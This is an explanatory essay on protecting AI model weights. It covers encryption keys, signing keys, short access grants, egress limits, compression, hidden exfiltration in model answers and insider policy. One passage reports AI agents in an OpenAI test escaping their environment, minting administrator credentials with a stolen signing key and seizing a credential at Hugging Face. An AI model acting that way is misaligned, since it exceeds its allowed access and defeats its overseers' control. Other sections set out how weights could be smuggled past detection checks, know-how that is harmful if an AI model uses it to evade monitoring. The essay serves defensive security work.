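In a common design, the lab encrypts each checkpoint with a separate *data key*. It then encrypts the data key with a *master key* that stays inside a key service, and stores the encrypted data key beside the checkpoint. During a grant, Ines's machine fetches the checkpoint and the encrypted data key, and sends the encrypted data key to the key service for decryption. Outside a grant, the key service rejects the request.

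The difference matters when, for example, a thief takes a backup disk containing an encrypted checkpoint. Revoking logins does not help, because the thief already has the file, but the thief still cannot read the weights without access to the key service. Similarly, an administrator who runs the storage can copy a checkpoint but cannot read it, as long as somebody else controls the key service.

Withholding a key does not end access immediately, as with the attached disk. Disabling a master key affects everyone who depends on it, so a lab should do that only in an emergency. To end one person's grant, the lab should remove that person's permission to use the master key.

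Ines may also be able to keep the data key if her machine receives it directly. A data key is typically 32 bytes, short enough to write on a slip of paper, and it decrypts any encrypted copy of that checkpoint she can find later. To stop this, the lab would have to re-encrypt the checkpoint under a new data key and destroy the old copies. A better design decrypts the checkpoint in separate hardware, as AWS does for attached disks, so that her programs never handle the data key.

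### The signing key

Every signed token depends on the broker's signing key. Anyone who has that key can write a token that names any holder, covers any checkpoint and expires at any time. They need no request or approver, and they leave no entry in the broker's log. The storage system accepts the token because the signature is genuine. Whoever can use the signing key therefore holds standing privilege over everything that accepts its signatures, even if the lab has removed every standing permission from its staff and programs.

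NIST describes two attacks that used forged credentials. In the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in December 2020, attackers forged login statements that let them bypass multi-factor authentication. In the other, attackers stole a signing key that should have worked only for a supplier's commercial customers. Government email systems also accepted the key because of faulty checks, and the attackers took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. NIST's draft requires organisations to give each key as narrow a scope as is reasonable and to make sure it does not work outside that scope. An AI lab should not use the same key to sign tokens for weight storage and the staff calendar.

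Some systems sign tokens with one shared secret instead of a public and private key pair. Any system that can check a token can then also forge one, so an attacker could steal the secret from any storage server. NIST's draft generally advises against shared secrets. Where an organisation does use them, each pair of issuer and receiving system needs its own secret, which limits the damage if one is stolen.

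A signing key is harder to steal if it is kept in a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures internally so that the key never has to leave it. NIST's draft requires one for government systems in the highest impact category. An attacker who takes over the broker can still get signatures from the device but cannot take the key, so the attacker cannot make new tokens after the lab has removed the attacker from the broker.

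But tokens the attacker made earlier may still work. An attacker who briefly controlled the device could have it sign 8,760 one-hour tokens, one for each hour of the coming year. Each would look normal when its hour came and would satisfy a one-hour limit on token lifetime.

Replacing the key cancels all of these tokens at once. In *key rotation*, the broker starts signing with a new key, the storage systems stop accepting the old one after a short overlap, and the lab destroys every copy of the old key, including backups. NIST's draft recommends using a signing key for at most 30 days if a cloud supplier shares it among customers, three months if the supplier keeps a separate key for each customer, and a year if the organisation runs the system on its own premises. A year seems too long for a key that protects model weights, because a thief who copied it on the first day could make one-hour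 tokens all year. Rotation also fails if the thief can get the new key the same way as the old one, so it matters who protects the broker.

A forged token is hard to detect because it passes every check on the token itself. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, warns that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with. But the broker has no record of issuing the forged token, so the lab can look for forgeries by comparing the token numbers in the storage log with those in the broker's log. A live check can catch a forgery immediately if the storage system confirms with the broker that it issued that exact token, which is another reason to use live checks for weights.

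In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents that obtained a signing key for one of OpenAI's internal services used it to make new administrator credentials, so they did not need to keep a lasting foothold there. The report also describes a temporary credential that an agent took at Hugging Face. The credential still worked for the agent, but its narrow scope blocked the agent's attempts at wider access.

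OpenAI later moved checkpoints of the research models involved to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them. According to its statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company also reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges". Reducing these privileges leaves fewer permissions for an intruder to steal, but it does not stop an intruder who can sign new administrator credentials, so OpenAI also has to protect its signing keys.

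## How much risk a shorter access window removes

Replacing standing access with short grants greatly reduces the risk from a thief who has an hour, but does very little against one who can wait ten days. The arithmetic here is simple and rough, and the numbers of people, requests and hours are illustrative.

### How many people hold access at once

Suppose 200 people at Ines's lab are eligible to read checkpoints, and each makes two four-hour requests a week. *Little's law*, a result from the study of queues, gives the average number who hold access at any moment:

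average holders = requests per hour × hours per grant

The lab receives 400 requests in a 168-hour week, or about 2.4 an hour. Each grant lasts four hours, so an average of 2.4 × 4 ≈ 9.5 people hold access at a time, compared with all 200 under standing access. A thief who takes over a random account at a random moment, and has to act immediately, therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of finding access there, rather than 100 per cent.

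The law holds for any pattern of requests as long as the averages are stable, but a weekly average hides variation within the week. If all the work happens in 50 office hours, about 32 people hold access during those hours and almost nobody does at night. An intruder who breaks in on a Tuesday morning then has about a one in six chance of finding access to use, compared with none at three on a Sunday morning. Short grants therefore help most when the fewest staff are around to notice an intruder.

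### A thief who waits

Now suppose the thief controls Ines's account for *t* hours and waits for her to obtain access. The thief succeeds if one of her grants began less than *D* hours before the break-in, where *D* is the length of a grant, or if one begins during the *t* hours afterwards. Any grant that starts within a span of *D* + *t* hours will do. If her requests come at random at an average rate *r*, the expected number in that span is *r*(*D* + *t*), and the chance of at least one is:

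P = 1 − exp(−r(D + t))

Two requests a week is a rate of 2/168, or about 0.012 an hour. The formula gives about 6 per cent for a thief with one hour and about 95 per cent for a thief with ten days.

The length of the grant hardly affects the second figure, because it contributes only 4 of the 244 hours. If the lab cut Ines's grants to one hour each, the one-hour thief's chance would fall from 6 to 2 per cent, but the ten-day thief's would fall only from 95 to 94. The ten-day thief's chance depends mainly on how often Ines requests access. The next table assumes that she needs eight hours of access a week and shows the effect of dividing those hours into different numbers of grants.

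| The thief controls her account for | One 8-hour grant a week | Two 4-hour grants | Eight 1-hour grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| 1 day | 17% | 28% | 70% |
| 10 days | 77% | 95% | Over 99% |

The average number of people with access is the same in every column, but the shortest grants give the thief the best odds because each new grant is another opportunity. A lab that shortens grants should therefore remove time that people were not using. Making people ask more often for the same amount of access helps the patient thief and inconveniences everyone else.

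The formula treats requests as equally likely at any hour. If Ines makes both her requests within a 50-hour working week, a thief who picks an hour in the middle of a working day has about an 18 per cent chance, three times the earlier figure.

It also assumes the thief is passive, which is probably the weakest assumption. A thief could file a request in Ines's name. If approvers miss one fraudulent request in ten, one request is more likely to succeed than an hour of waiting, and if approval is automatic, the request always succeeds. A thief could also get Ines to make a request herself, for instance by damaging a training run so that she has to open a checkpoint to diagnose it.

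The risk also depends on how valuable the granted access is. In the earlier example of sorting requests by risk, 20 of the lab's 400 weekly requests were for flagship weights. If all 200 people made those requests equally often, a thief who waited ten days in a random account would have about a 14 per cent chance of finding an open grant for those weights. But if ten people make all 20 requests, each makes two a week, and a thief who targets one of the ten is back to a 95 per cent chance. Job titles may be enough to identify them. If a thief controls five ordinary accounts for one hour instead of a single account, the chance of finding any open grant rises from 6 to 26 per cent.

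Finally, the formula leaves out the chance that the lab finds the thief first. Suppose the lab is equally likely to find an intruder at any moment, and takes ten days on average. The thief then has about a 75 per cent chance of encountering a grant before being found. If the lab takes one day on average, that chance falls to about 26 per cent. Under standing access, the same improvement in detection would make almost no difference, because the thief could finish within minutes of breaking in. Short grants mostly make patient thieves wait, and the lab has to use that time to find them.

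### How long a copy takes

A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second moves one terabyte (eight trillion bits) in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, so a four-hour grant leaves enough time to copy a terabyte 18 times. Shortening the grant would not prevent copying, because the grant would have to last less than 13 minutes, and Ines could hardly do useful work in that time.

An egress limit can keep a one-terabyte transfer from finishing in a four-hour grant if it holds the flow below about 556 megabits a second (eight trillion bits divided by 14,400 seconds). But at 500 megabits a second, a thief could copy 900 gigabytes during the first grant and the rest during the second. To keep the transfer from finishing over 80 hours of repeated grants, which Ines would accumulate in ten weeks, the limit must be below about 28 megabits a second.

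A speed limit alone only determines how long the theft takes. The lab also needs to add up the volume that leaves over months, across all people and machines. If each of the 200 eligible people may take out five gigabytes, together they may take out a terabyte. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a theft in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is only 100 megabytes per server, which would look unremarkable on its own.

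In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued for limiting the total volume of data leaving the servers. Weights are very large files compared with emails or source code, so it might be possible to set a limit that lets customers use the model but prevents even an attacker who has completely taken over the servers from getting the weights out. The limit is also fairly simple to enforce. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, which discusses a related use of such limits, notes that they measure only the amount and rate of communication. A thief therefore gains nothing by encrypting or disguising the stolen file.

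### Egress limits at Anthropic

Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress limits in May 2025 along with its other ASL-3 protections, and described them as more experimental than the rest. It said that to build them it had to work out how data leaves its systems, which also helped it detect attacks. It expected to reach limits low enough that stealing weights "before being detected is very difficult", even for an attacker who had otherwise broken in. Such limits would slow a theft, but someone would still have to notice it.

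Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 makes the similarly modest claim that the egress limits make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The report also lists hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, but this would not interrupt a 13-minute copy. Another listed control complements the egress limits better by rejecting operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. A thief with a stolen token then has to work from inside Anthropic's network and send the weights out through the boundary where the limits apply.

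The list gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot compare it with the calculations above. The next Risk Report, in August 2026, did not resolve this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on it, says that egress limits are still among the ten listed controls, but that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The commentary also says that Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder, because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies and because stealing weights becomes more attractive as the company closes off other ways to exploit its models.

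Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and that fewer human and automated accounts have standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. Blocking by default makes a limit on outbound data volume much easier to operate, because the lab has to measure only the routes it has opened.

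The logical end point is a network with no outside connection. In May 2025, Anthropic said this might eventually be necessary. A year later, its Frontier Safety Roadmap recorded doubts that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October 2026, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future".

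### The physical limit in the SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft that turns RAND's highest security level into specific requirements, sets the limit in hardware. Systems that work directly with weights sit in a "Weight Enclave", a separate network inside a larger one that has no outside connections. The *Prevent Exfiltration* control requires a physical cap on the data leaving each enclave, so an attacker who takes over the software cannot raise the cap. The standard also calls for monitoring and records of how much bandwidth people use, but the cap is meant to hold even if those measures fail.

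The control depends on the explicit assumption that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where that is false, the lab needs other controls. The standard does not specify how low the cap should be, and its *Open Questions* page lists the thresholds as unresolved.

A lab can choose a threshold by estimating how long the weights will be worth stealing. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a leak lasting months or years may give the thief a model that is no longer valuable. If a lab decides that a one-terabyte model needs a year's protection, the cap is about 0.25 megabits a second, or 2.7 gigabytes a day, for all enclaves combined. If ten enclaves held the same model and each had that cap, a thief who broke into all ten could assemble a copy in about five weeks.

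### Legitimate large transfers

A lab also has its own reasons to move weights. Anthropic's February report says customers can use its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service, so releasing a new model presumably means sending several copies to other companies' data centres. If a cap were set low enough that stealing the weights would take a year, each of these copies would also take a year.

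The SL5 standard proposes moving large files on encrypted disks. Under *Isolation of System Components*, each enclave occupies a single building, and no network may connect enclaves directly. Disks work well for an occasional release, but not for a training run spread over several sites, which normally have to exchange large updates constantly. The standard's *Security Architecture Overview* says that such training may be infeasible under this rule, and suggests a speculative alternative in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media.

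A lab that is not ready to send large files by courier will want an exception to its egress limit, and a thief would look for a permanent one. It is safer to grant access for each large transfer separately. Each grant should cover one named file and one destination, require two approvers, and open a route that closes afterwards. The file should be encrypted before it leaves, and only hardware at the receiving site should be able to obtain the key.

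The assumption about size can also fail for research. Suppose Ines wants to record what every layer of a model computes as it reads a text. If the model has 100 layers with 16,000 two-byte values in each, she records 3.2 megabytes per token (a word or piece of a word). A million tokens would produce 3.2 terabytes, more than the weights. She has to analyse this data inside the protected environment and take out only the results. The SL5 standard recommends the same approach for other work, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its responses before they cross the boundary.

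Small models get little protection from an egress limit. A ten-gigabyte model crosses a 28-megabit limit in about 48 minutes.

### Compression

A thief can also compress the file. Companies usually need compressed models to run fast, but a thief can accept a file that takes a lot of work to restore. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how small the file could get under this looser requirement. They split the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical patterns, and repeated the process on the remaining errors. After decompressing the model, they retrained it briefly to repair the damage.

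They report compressing Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, 16-fold with a 1.6 per cent loss of accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Retraining the compressed model to recover its accuracy took one billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of what the model's developer had used. A model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same retraining, so a thief would still need the stolen file.

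The paper's range extends to 100-fold compression, which would tighten the necessary limits drastically:

| What the thief sends | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Limit that prevents a copy in 4 hours | Limit that prevents a copy in 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, uncompressed | 13 minutes | 556 megabits a second | 28 megabits a second |
| 62.5 GB (16-fold) | 50 seconds | 35 | 1.7 |
| 10 GB (100-fold) | 8 seconds | 5.6 | 0.28 |

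The 16-fold result deserves more confidence than the 100-fold one. Brown and colleagues suggest that even 160-fold compression may be possible for a 70-billion-parameter model, but they infer this from how closely the compressed weights match the originals, without restoring the model and testing it. The 16-fold figure also assumes that the weights start at about 16 bits each. If the terabyte is already a compressed version at four bits each, compressing it to the 1.15 bits they reached would shrink it only about 3.5-fold. The thief would also have to run the compression inside the lab, and somebody might notice such a large job. Even so, a lab that bases its limit on the size of the uncompressed file is probably setting it far too high.

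### Theft hidden in the model's own answers

A public service has to send data to its customers, often hundreds of gigabytes a day. A thief who controls the servers can hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers, for example by choosing between equally natural words, and collect them through fake customer accounts. The thief does not need anyone to grant access, because the servers hold the weights as long as the service runs.

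Brown and colleagues give a simple formula for how long it takes:

days needed = compressed size ÷ (data sent to each account per day × number of accounts × share of that data that can hide weights)

Doubling the number of fake accounts halves the time, so a limit on each customer achieves little by itself. The lab can also reduce the last term, the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues have a separate, trusted machine repeat the model's work with the same random seed (the number that fixes its random choices) and check that it gets the same words. Small differences in hardware cause some mismatches even without a theft, so a thief can still hide a little data. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the usable share to below 0.5 per cent. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day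 would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

That estimate is for uncompressed weights. Compressing them 16-fold would cut the time from 200 days to 12 or 13. If the lab has a 1 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected rises from 13 per cent to 88 per cent. But these times are for a thief who can use all of the service's traffic. A thief whose fake accounts receive 1 per cent of it would need over three years, even with compression. By October 2026 Anthropic had a prototype of this kind of check running on its live service. It had also begun signing all its internal traffic in tokens, which had caught one harmless fault.

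The lab could also shrink its legitimate traffic and lower the limit to match. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more briefly, then compressed them to about 3 per cent of their original size. If a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day could do this for every answer, it would need to send only 30 gigabytes a day, and a thief who used that entire allowance would need about 33 days to extract an uncompressed terabyte. However, customers would receive shortened answers, which many would not accept.

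None of this protects small secrets. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a check that a lab can run after every answer, indefinitely, while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. The check quickly caught attackers who did not know the random seed, but some attacks that took the seed into account escaped detection for 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, while leaking a checkpoint's 32-byte data key would take about 8,500, or a few long answers. Such keys therefore still need to be kept in separate hardware, even with a tight egress limit.

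## Access for researchers and outside evaluators

Most research does not require opening a checkpoint, though Ines had to open one to find out why her model had got worse at arithmetic. Researchers usually need a model's answers, a record of what happens inside it, or a new version trained on their own data. A lab can provide all of these while keeping the weights on machines the researchers do not control.

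### What each kind of work needs

Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and mostly requires access to the model's outputs. Ines sends questions and scores the answers. For some tests, she also wants the probability the model gave each possible next word, because these probabilities show how close it came to answering differently.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Much of it depends on *activations*, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text. Researchers may record these numbers, or change one and see how the model's answer changes. Some work studies the weights directly, but much of it doesn't need to.

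Fine-tuning changes the weights, so some program has to read and write them, but Ines does not need that permission herself. She can give her data and settings to a *managed job*, which the lab's own software runs for her, and then query the result. Many fine-tuning methods leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on called an adapter, often less than 1 per cent of the model's size. A stolen adapter is of little use without the original weights.

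Engineers speeding up a model can often use random weights in the same arrangement as the real ones, because a multiplication takes about as long whatever the values are. This doesn't work for models in which the values determine which parts run, and somebody still has to check accuracy on the real weights.

Debugging a failed training run is the hardest work to do remotely. Researchers start with logs and charts, which are not very sensitive. If those don't reveal the cause, researchers may need the weights, the rest of the saved training state, or the memory of a particular machine, and they often can't tell which until they have looked at the others.

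### From a query to a copy

The forms of access below run roughly from the least dangerous to the most.

| Form of access | What Ines can do | What a thief with her access can take |
|---|---|---|
| Text interface | Ask questions and read answers | Use of the model while access lasts, and answers with which to train an imitation |
| Text with probabilities | Score answers more finely | A better imitation from fewer questions, and possibly a fragment of the weights |
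| Managed job | Fine-tune, or run an approved analysis | Use of a version without its safety training, through the lab's interface |
| Activations | Study the model's internal computation | Whole layers, if she can export enough data |
| Isolated workspace | Run her own code on the loaded weights | Whatever fits through the exit |
| Raw copy | Anything | The whole model, permanently |

Training an imitation on another model's answers is called *distillation*. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) count it as a form of model theft. As an example, they cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. They also cite Nicholas Carlini and others, who showed that an outsider could steal part of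 a production language model.

Anyone who can record a model's activations may be able to reconstruct its weights. Much of a model consists of steps that multiply a list of numbers *x* by a grid of weights *W* to give *y* = *Wx*. If the grid has 16,000 rows and 16,000 columns, anyone who records *x* and *y* for 16,000 sufficiently varied tokens can solve for *W*. At two bytes per value, the recordings take up about one gigabyte, twice the size of the grid. Rounding makes the solution approximate, but recording more tokens improves it. If an interface lets a researcher record the numbers on both sides of every multiplication, the lab should limit that researcher's exports as strictly as it limits the weights. An interface that returns only averages or a few chosen values reveals far less.

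Expiry is useful for every form of access except giving researchers a copy of the weights. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Revoking the researchers' logins would not have affected the copies already downloaded.

### Why research fits short grants badly

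Suppose Ines knows only that a fault began somewhere in a series of 64 checkpoints. The quickest way to find where it began is to test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the start of the fault, and repeat. This takes six tests, and each result determines which checkpoint she needs next. If she requests them one at a time, and each approval takes 20 minutes and each test takes ten, she waits two hours for approvals and spends one hour testing. She could request all 64 at the start, but her grant would cover more than ten times as many checkpoints as she will open.

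A researcher's reasons for requesting access go out of date as she works. She may be comparing two checkpoints and, an hour later, suspect the training data. "Looking around" would honestly describe the session, but an approver couldn't check that reason, so researchers learn to write something that sounds more definite. Reviewers then find mismatches between the request form and the log in innocent sessions, which makes a dishonest session harder to spot.

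Some sessions last for days. Suppose Ines is reproducing a fault on 512 chips that cost $3 an hour each. If each access grant lasts eight hours, a 72-hour session needs eight renewals. If the system closes her session at each renewal and reloading takes 40 minutes, she loses more than five hours, or about $8,200 of computing time. The scheduler may also give her idle machines to another team, and she could wait days to get them back. A lab might accept these losses to protect its flagship weights. If it imposes the same rule on every model, researchers will ask for exceptions, some with good reason.

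### Remedies, and the standing access they restore

The simplest remedy is to reduce how often people need the sensitive model. Ines can write and test most of her code on a small or public model and request the flagship only for the final runs. This does not restore any standing access, but some faults appear only in the largest models.

*Managed interfaces* move standing access from people to a service. In October 2024, Anthropic included research tools "without direct access to model weights" in its plans for ASL-3 security. Such a service has to keep models loaded all day, so it has permanent access to them. In effect, anyone who can change its code has that access too. Watching six maintainers is easier than watching 200 researchers, but an attacker has one obvious target. The lab can reduce the damage from a breach by running a separate service for each model. It also has to limit what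 researchers can submit, because an interface that accepts any code lets them do nearly as much as they could in a workspace.

A *project-level grant* replaces dozens of small approvals with one that, for example, lets eight people use a list of checkpoints for six weeks. If each person works with the weights for eight hours a week, each holds an unused permission for 960 of the 1,008 hours, which is standing access with an end date. The lab can avoid most of this if the project approval only makes people eligible for access, and each person must touch a hardware key to start a session. A thief who has only a researcher's password then can't start a session, though one who controls the researcher's laptop can wait for the researcher to touch the key.

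An *isolated workspace* separates the machine's access from the person's. The weights stay loaded on the machine for the length of the project, and a researcher or evaluator connects through a gateway under a short-lived access grant. When the grant ends, the gateway drops the connection but leaves the machine's memory intact, so the user can resume the next morning without reloading anything. The workspace keeps standing access to the weights, so any code left running can read them overnight. The lab therefore has to block outgoing connections and inspect whatever the user takes out.

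Confining researchers to a project's files also makes decoys more useful. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights that would reveal an intruder who opened them. Researchers will open such decoys by accident if they can browse freely, but should never come across them in a workspace limited to their project.

*Renewal without interruption* means that the broker sends an approver a renewal request before a grant ends and extends the session if the approver agrees. Ines keeps her access for as long as approvers keep agreeing. If nobody answers, the system should disconnect her but preserve her work. Otherwise approvers will rarely refuse, because they will know that a refusal destroys three days of computing.

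For flagship weights, the best approach is probably to provide managed interfaces for routine work and isolated workspaces for debugging and more exploratory research, without giving anyone raw copies. Standing access still exists, but machines hold it, and the lab can restrict what those machines send out much more tightly than it can restrict a researcher's laptop.

### Who counts as an insider

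A lab that limits its researchers' access still has to decide whether its security should withstand the researchers themselves. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic reduced the range of insiders its ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, whom a footnote defines as those who have or can request access to systems that process model weights.

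"Sophisticated" here refers to permission, not skill. A new researcher who is eligible for a grant counts as sophisticated, while an expert hacker on the payroll who cannot request one is a "basic" insider, whom the standard covers. The two definitions overlap. A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access", which is true of Ines between grants, but she also counts as sophisticated because she can request access. Anthropic presumably meant to exclude her from the basic category.

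Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The standard applied to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic worried mainly that many users would gain access to an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It thought the relatively few employees capable of stealing the weights did not change the risk much. The standard also applied to models that could automate junior research work. For those, Anthropic was more concerned about sabotage by the AI systems themselves.

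The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because a single employee who publishes the weights gives everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic can fairly answer that few employees would do this, but the risk also depends on how many are eligible for access. If each eligible person had a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft would be about 1 per cent with 100 people and 26 per cent with 3,000.

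Just-in-time access can increase the number of people outside the standard, because everyone eligible for access counts. If a lab replaces permanent access for 40 people with just-in-time eligibility for 200 researchers, that number rises from 40 to 200, even if only about ten hold access at any moment.

The day after the ASL-3 announcement, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its requirements, and that "lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work. Greenblatt also doubted that the change was small, because outsiders did not know what share of employees could get this access and Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" covered.

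Critics added that the exclusion also undermines protection against outsiders. The standard still covers organised criminals, who commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. A criminal using Ines's login looks much like Ines to the storage system. Many of the controls that would stop the criminal should also hinder Ines acting alone, so if Anthropic cannot stop her, its protection against the criminal is doubtful. This objection is persuasive, although device checks and alerts to Ines do stop some thieves without stopping her.

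In late 2025 the argument extended to the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. One critic argued that a corporate espionage team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could physically access the machines, and that Anthropic had promised under the standard to protect against such teams. An Anthropic employee replied that the May change had excluded this threat. The critic answered that counting cloud companies' staff as insiders would increase the excluded group from perhaps 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000.

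The employee then gave a narrower reading, in which sophisticated insiders were people with authorised access to the weights. Cloud staff who could touch the machines but lacked that access remained in scope, and the employee believed Anthropic was well protected against them. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorised access, and asked colleagues why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights" but could not find out. Anthropic's deputy head of information security said separately that the ASL-3 protections applied in cloud environments without exceptions. None of these replies gave the number of people in the excluded group. The narrower reading seems more sensible as policy, but it does not match the footnote's wording.

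Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, no longer defines insiders in its main text, and the exclusion appears only in the changelog entry for May 2025. For models that could help produce known types of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It designed those protections under the earlier exclusion, and the new text does not make clear whether they must now withstand an eligible employee.

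The new policy is much stricter about AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Developers of such systems should be able to argue strongly that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive, would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February rewrite, points out that Anthropic does not commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. These searches may identify a thief, but possibly only after the weights have been stolen.

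### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test developers' models independently. Their access is harder to control than an employee's because the developer does not manage their laptops, hire their staff or see their internal logs. With financial support from Google, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts on the problem and held three workshops in late 2025. Their report covers closed models and private evaluators, but not access by government regulators.

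The report uses three levels of access from earlier work by Jacob Charnock and others. At AL1, or "black-box" access, evaluators send queries and see the answers. AL2 adds partial access to the internals, such as output probabilities, fine-tuning and the model's raw reasoning. AL3 gives full access to weights, training data and documentation. Testing safeguards may require only AL1. Researchers studying why a model behaves as it does need more access, because answers alone can lead them to the wrong cause.

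Hurel and colleagues then rate each path into a model by how much it would help with each kind of attack. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that path, not that the attack is likely. The table leaves out three of their eight risk columns, and a dash marks risks they considered not applicable.

| Access path | Model theft | Altering the model | Bypassing safeguards | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the work |
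|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | – | High | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | Medium | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | Medium | – | High |
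| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | High | High |

In the omitted columns, the report rates training data high for helping a rival reconstruct the developer's methods. It also rates reading internals, training data and evaluation data high for accidental exposure. Overall, it ranks permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous path, and queries and evaluation results as the least dangerous.

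Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and a lab should not treat a dash as a reason to relax its controls. It clearly matters if an evaluator's read access to weights outlasts the contract, because a thief then has longer to copy them. The dash for stolen credentials under tools and environment is also odd, because that path includes login tokens and another table in the same report lists credential theft among that path's risks.

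Even queries can be dangerous if the safeguards are off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending queries, and used it to run models outside their assigned work. Anthropic discovered this in April 2026 after an outside tip. They had this access for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without filters to block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but a key that expired daily and worked only for the assigned models would have limited the misuse even before anyone noticed it.

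In one respect, short grants suit evaluators better than they suit Ines, because an evaluation has a contract, a defined scope and an end date, and a broker can enforce all three. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry, a checklist for closing access and a search for dormant evaluation accounts. They assign the technical controls to the developer and nearly all the others to the developer and evaluator jointly. They also suggest assessing an evaluator's own security before granting access, which is sensible because a small non-profit may be easier to break into than the lab.

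Approving each request separately causes a problem for outside evaluators that employees do not face, because an evaluator who has to justify access to each checkpoint reveals the planned tests to the developer. The developer can then refuse or delay awkward requests. It is better to agree on the full scope at the start and let the access broker automatically approve any request within it. However, no person would then review requests from a thief who took over the evaluator's account, so this kind of deep access belongs in an isolated workspace run by the developer, where the evaluator can choose the tests but cannot copy the weights out.

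Evaluators have to take their results away with them. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a weapon, or a list of questions that get past the model's safeguards, remains dangerous after the evaluator's access has ended. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to have rules for storing, sending and keeping transcripts, and contracts that require them to destroy data. The developer cannot enforce these rules by withdrawing access, so it has to rely largely on the evaluator to follow them.

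## Access for training jobs and other automated software

A researcher or evaluator needs the weights for hours or days, but a training run may need them continuously for two months, mostly unattended. Suppose Ines's team submits a run that trains an existing checkpoint for another 60 days on 60 machines. The lab can approve the run like any other request. After that, a program holds the access, so the lab can't require a touch on a hardware key or a reason for opening a file.

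### The permissions a run needs

| Stage | Permission | How often the run uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Start a job on the cluster | Once, and Ines holds this one herself |
| Start-up | Read the program and its libraries | At the start and after each failure |
| Start-up | Read the training data | At the start and after each failure, or constantly if the data does not fit in memory |
| Start-up | Read the starting checkpoint | Usually once |
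| Training | Write checkpoints and logs | Every few hours for checkpoints, constantly for logs |
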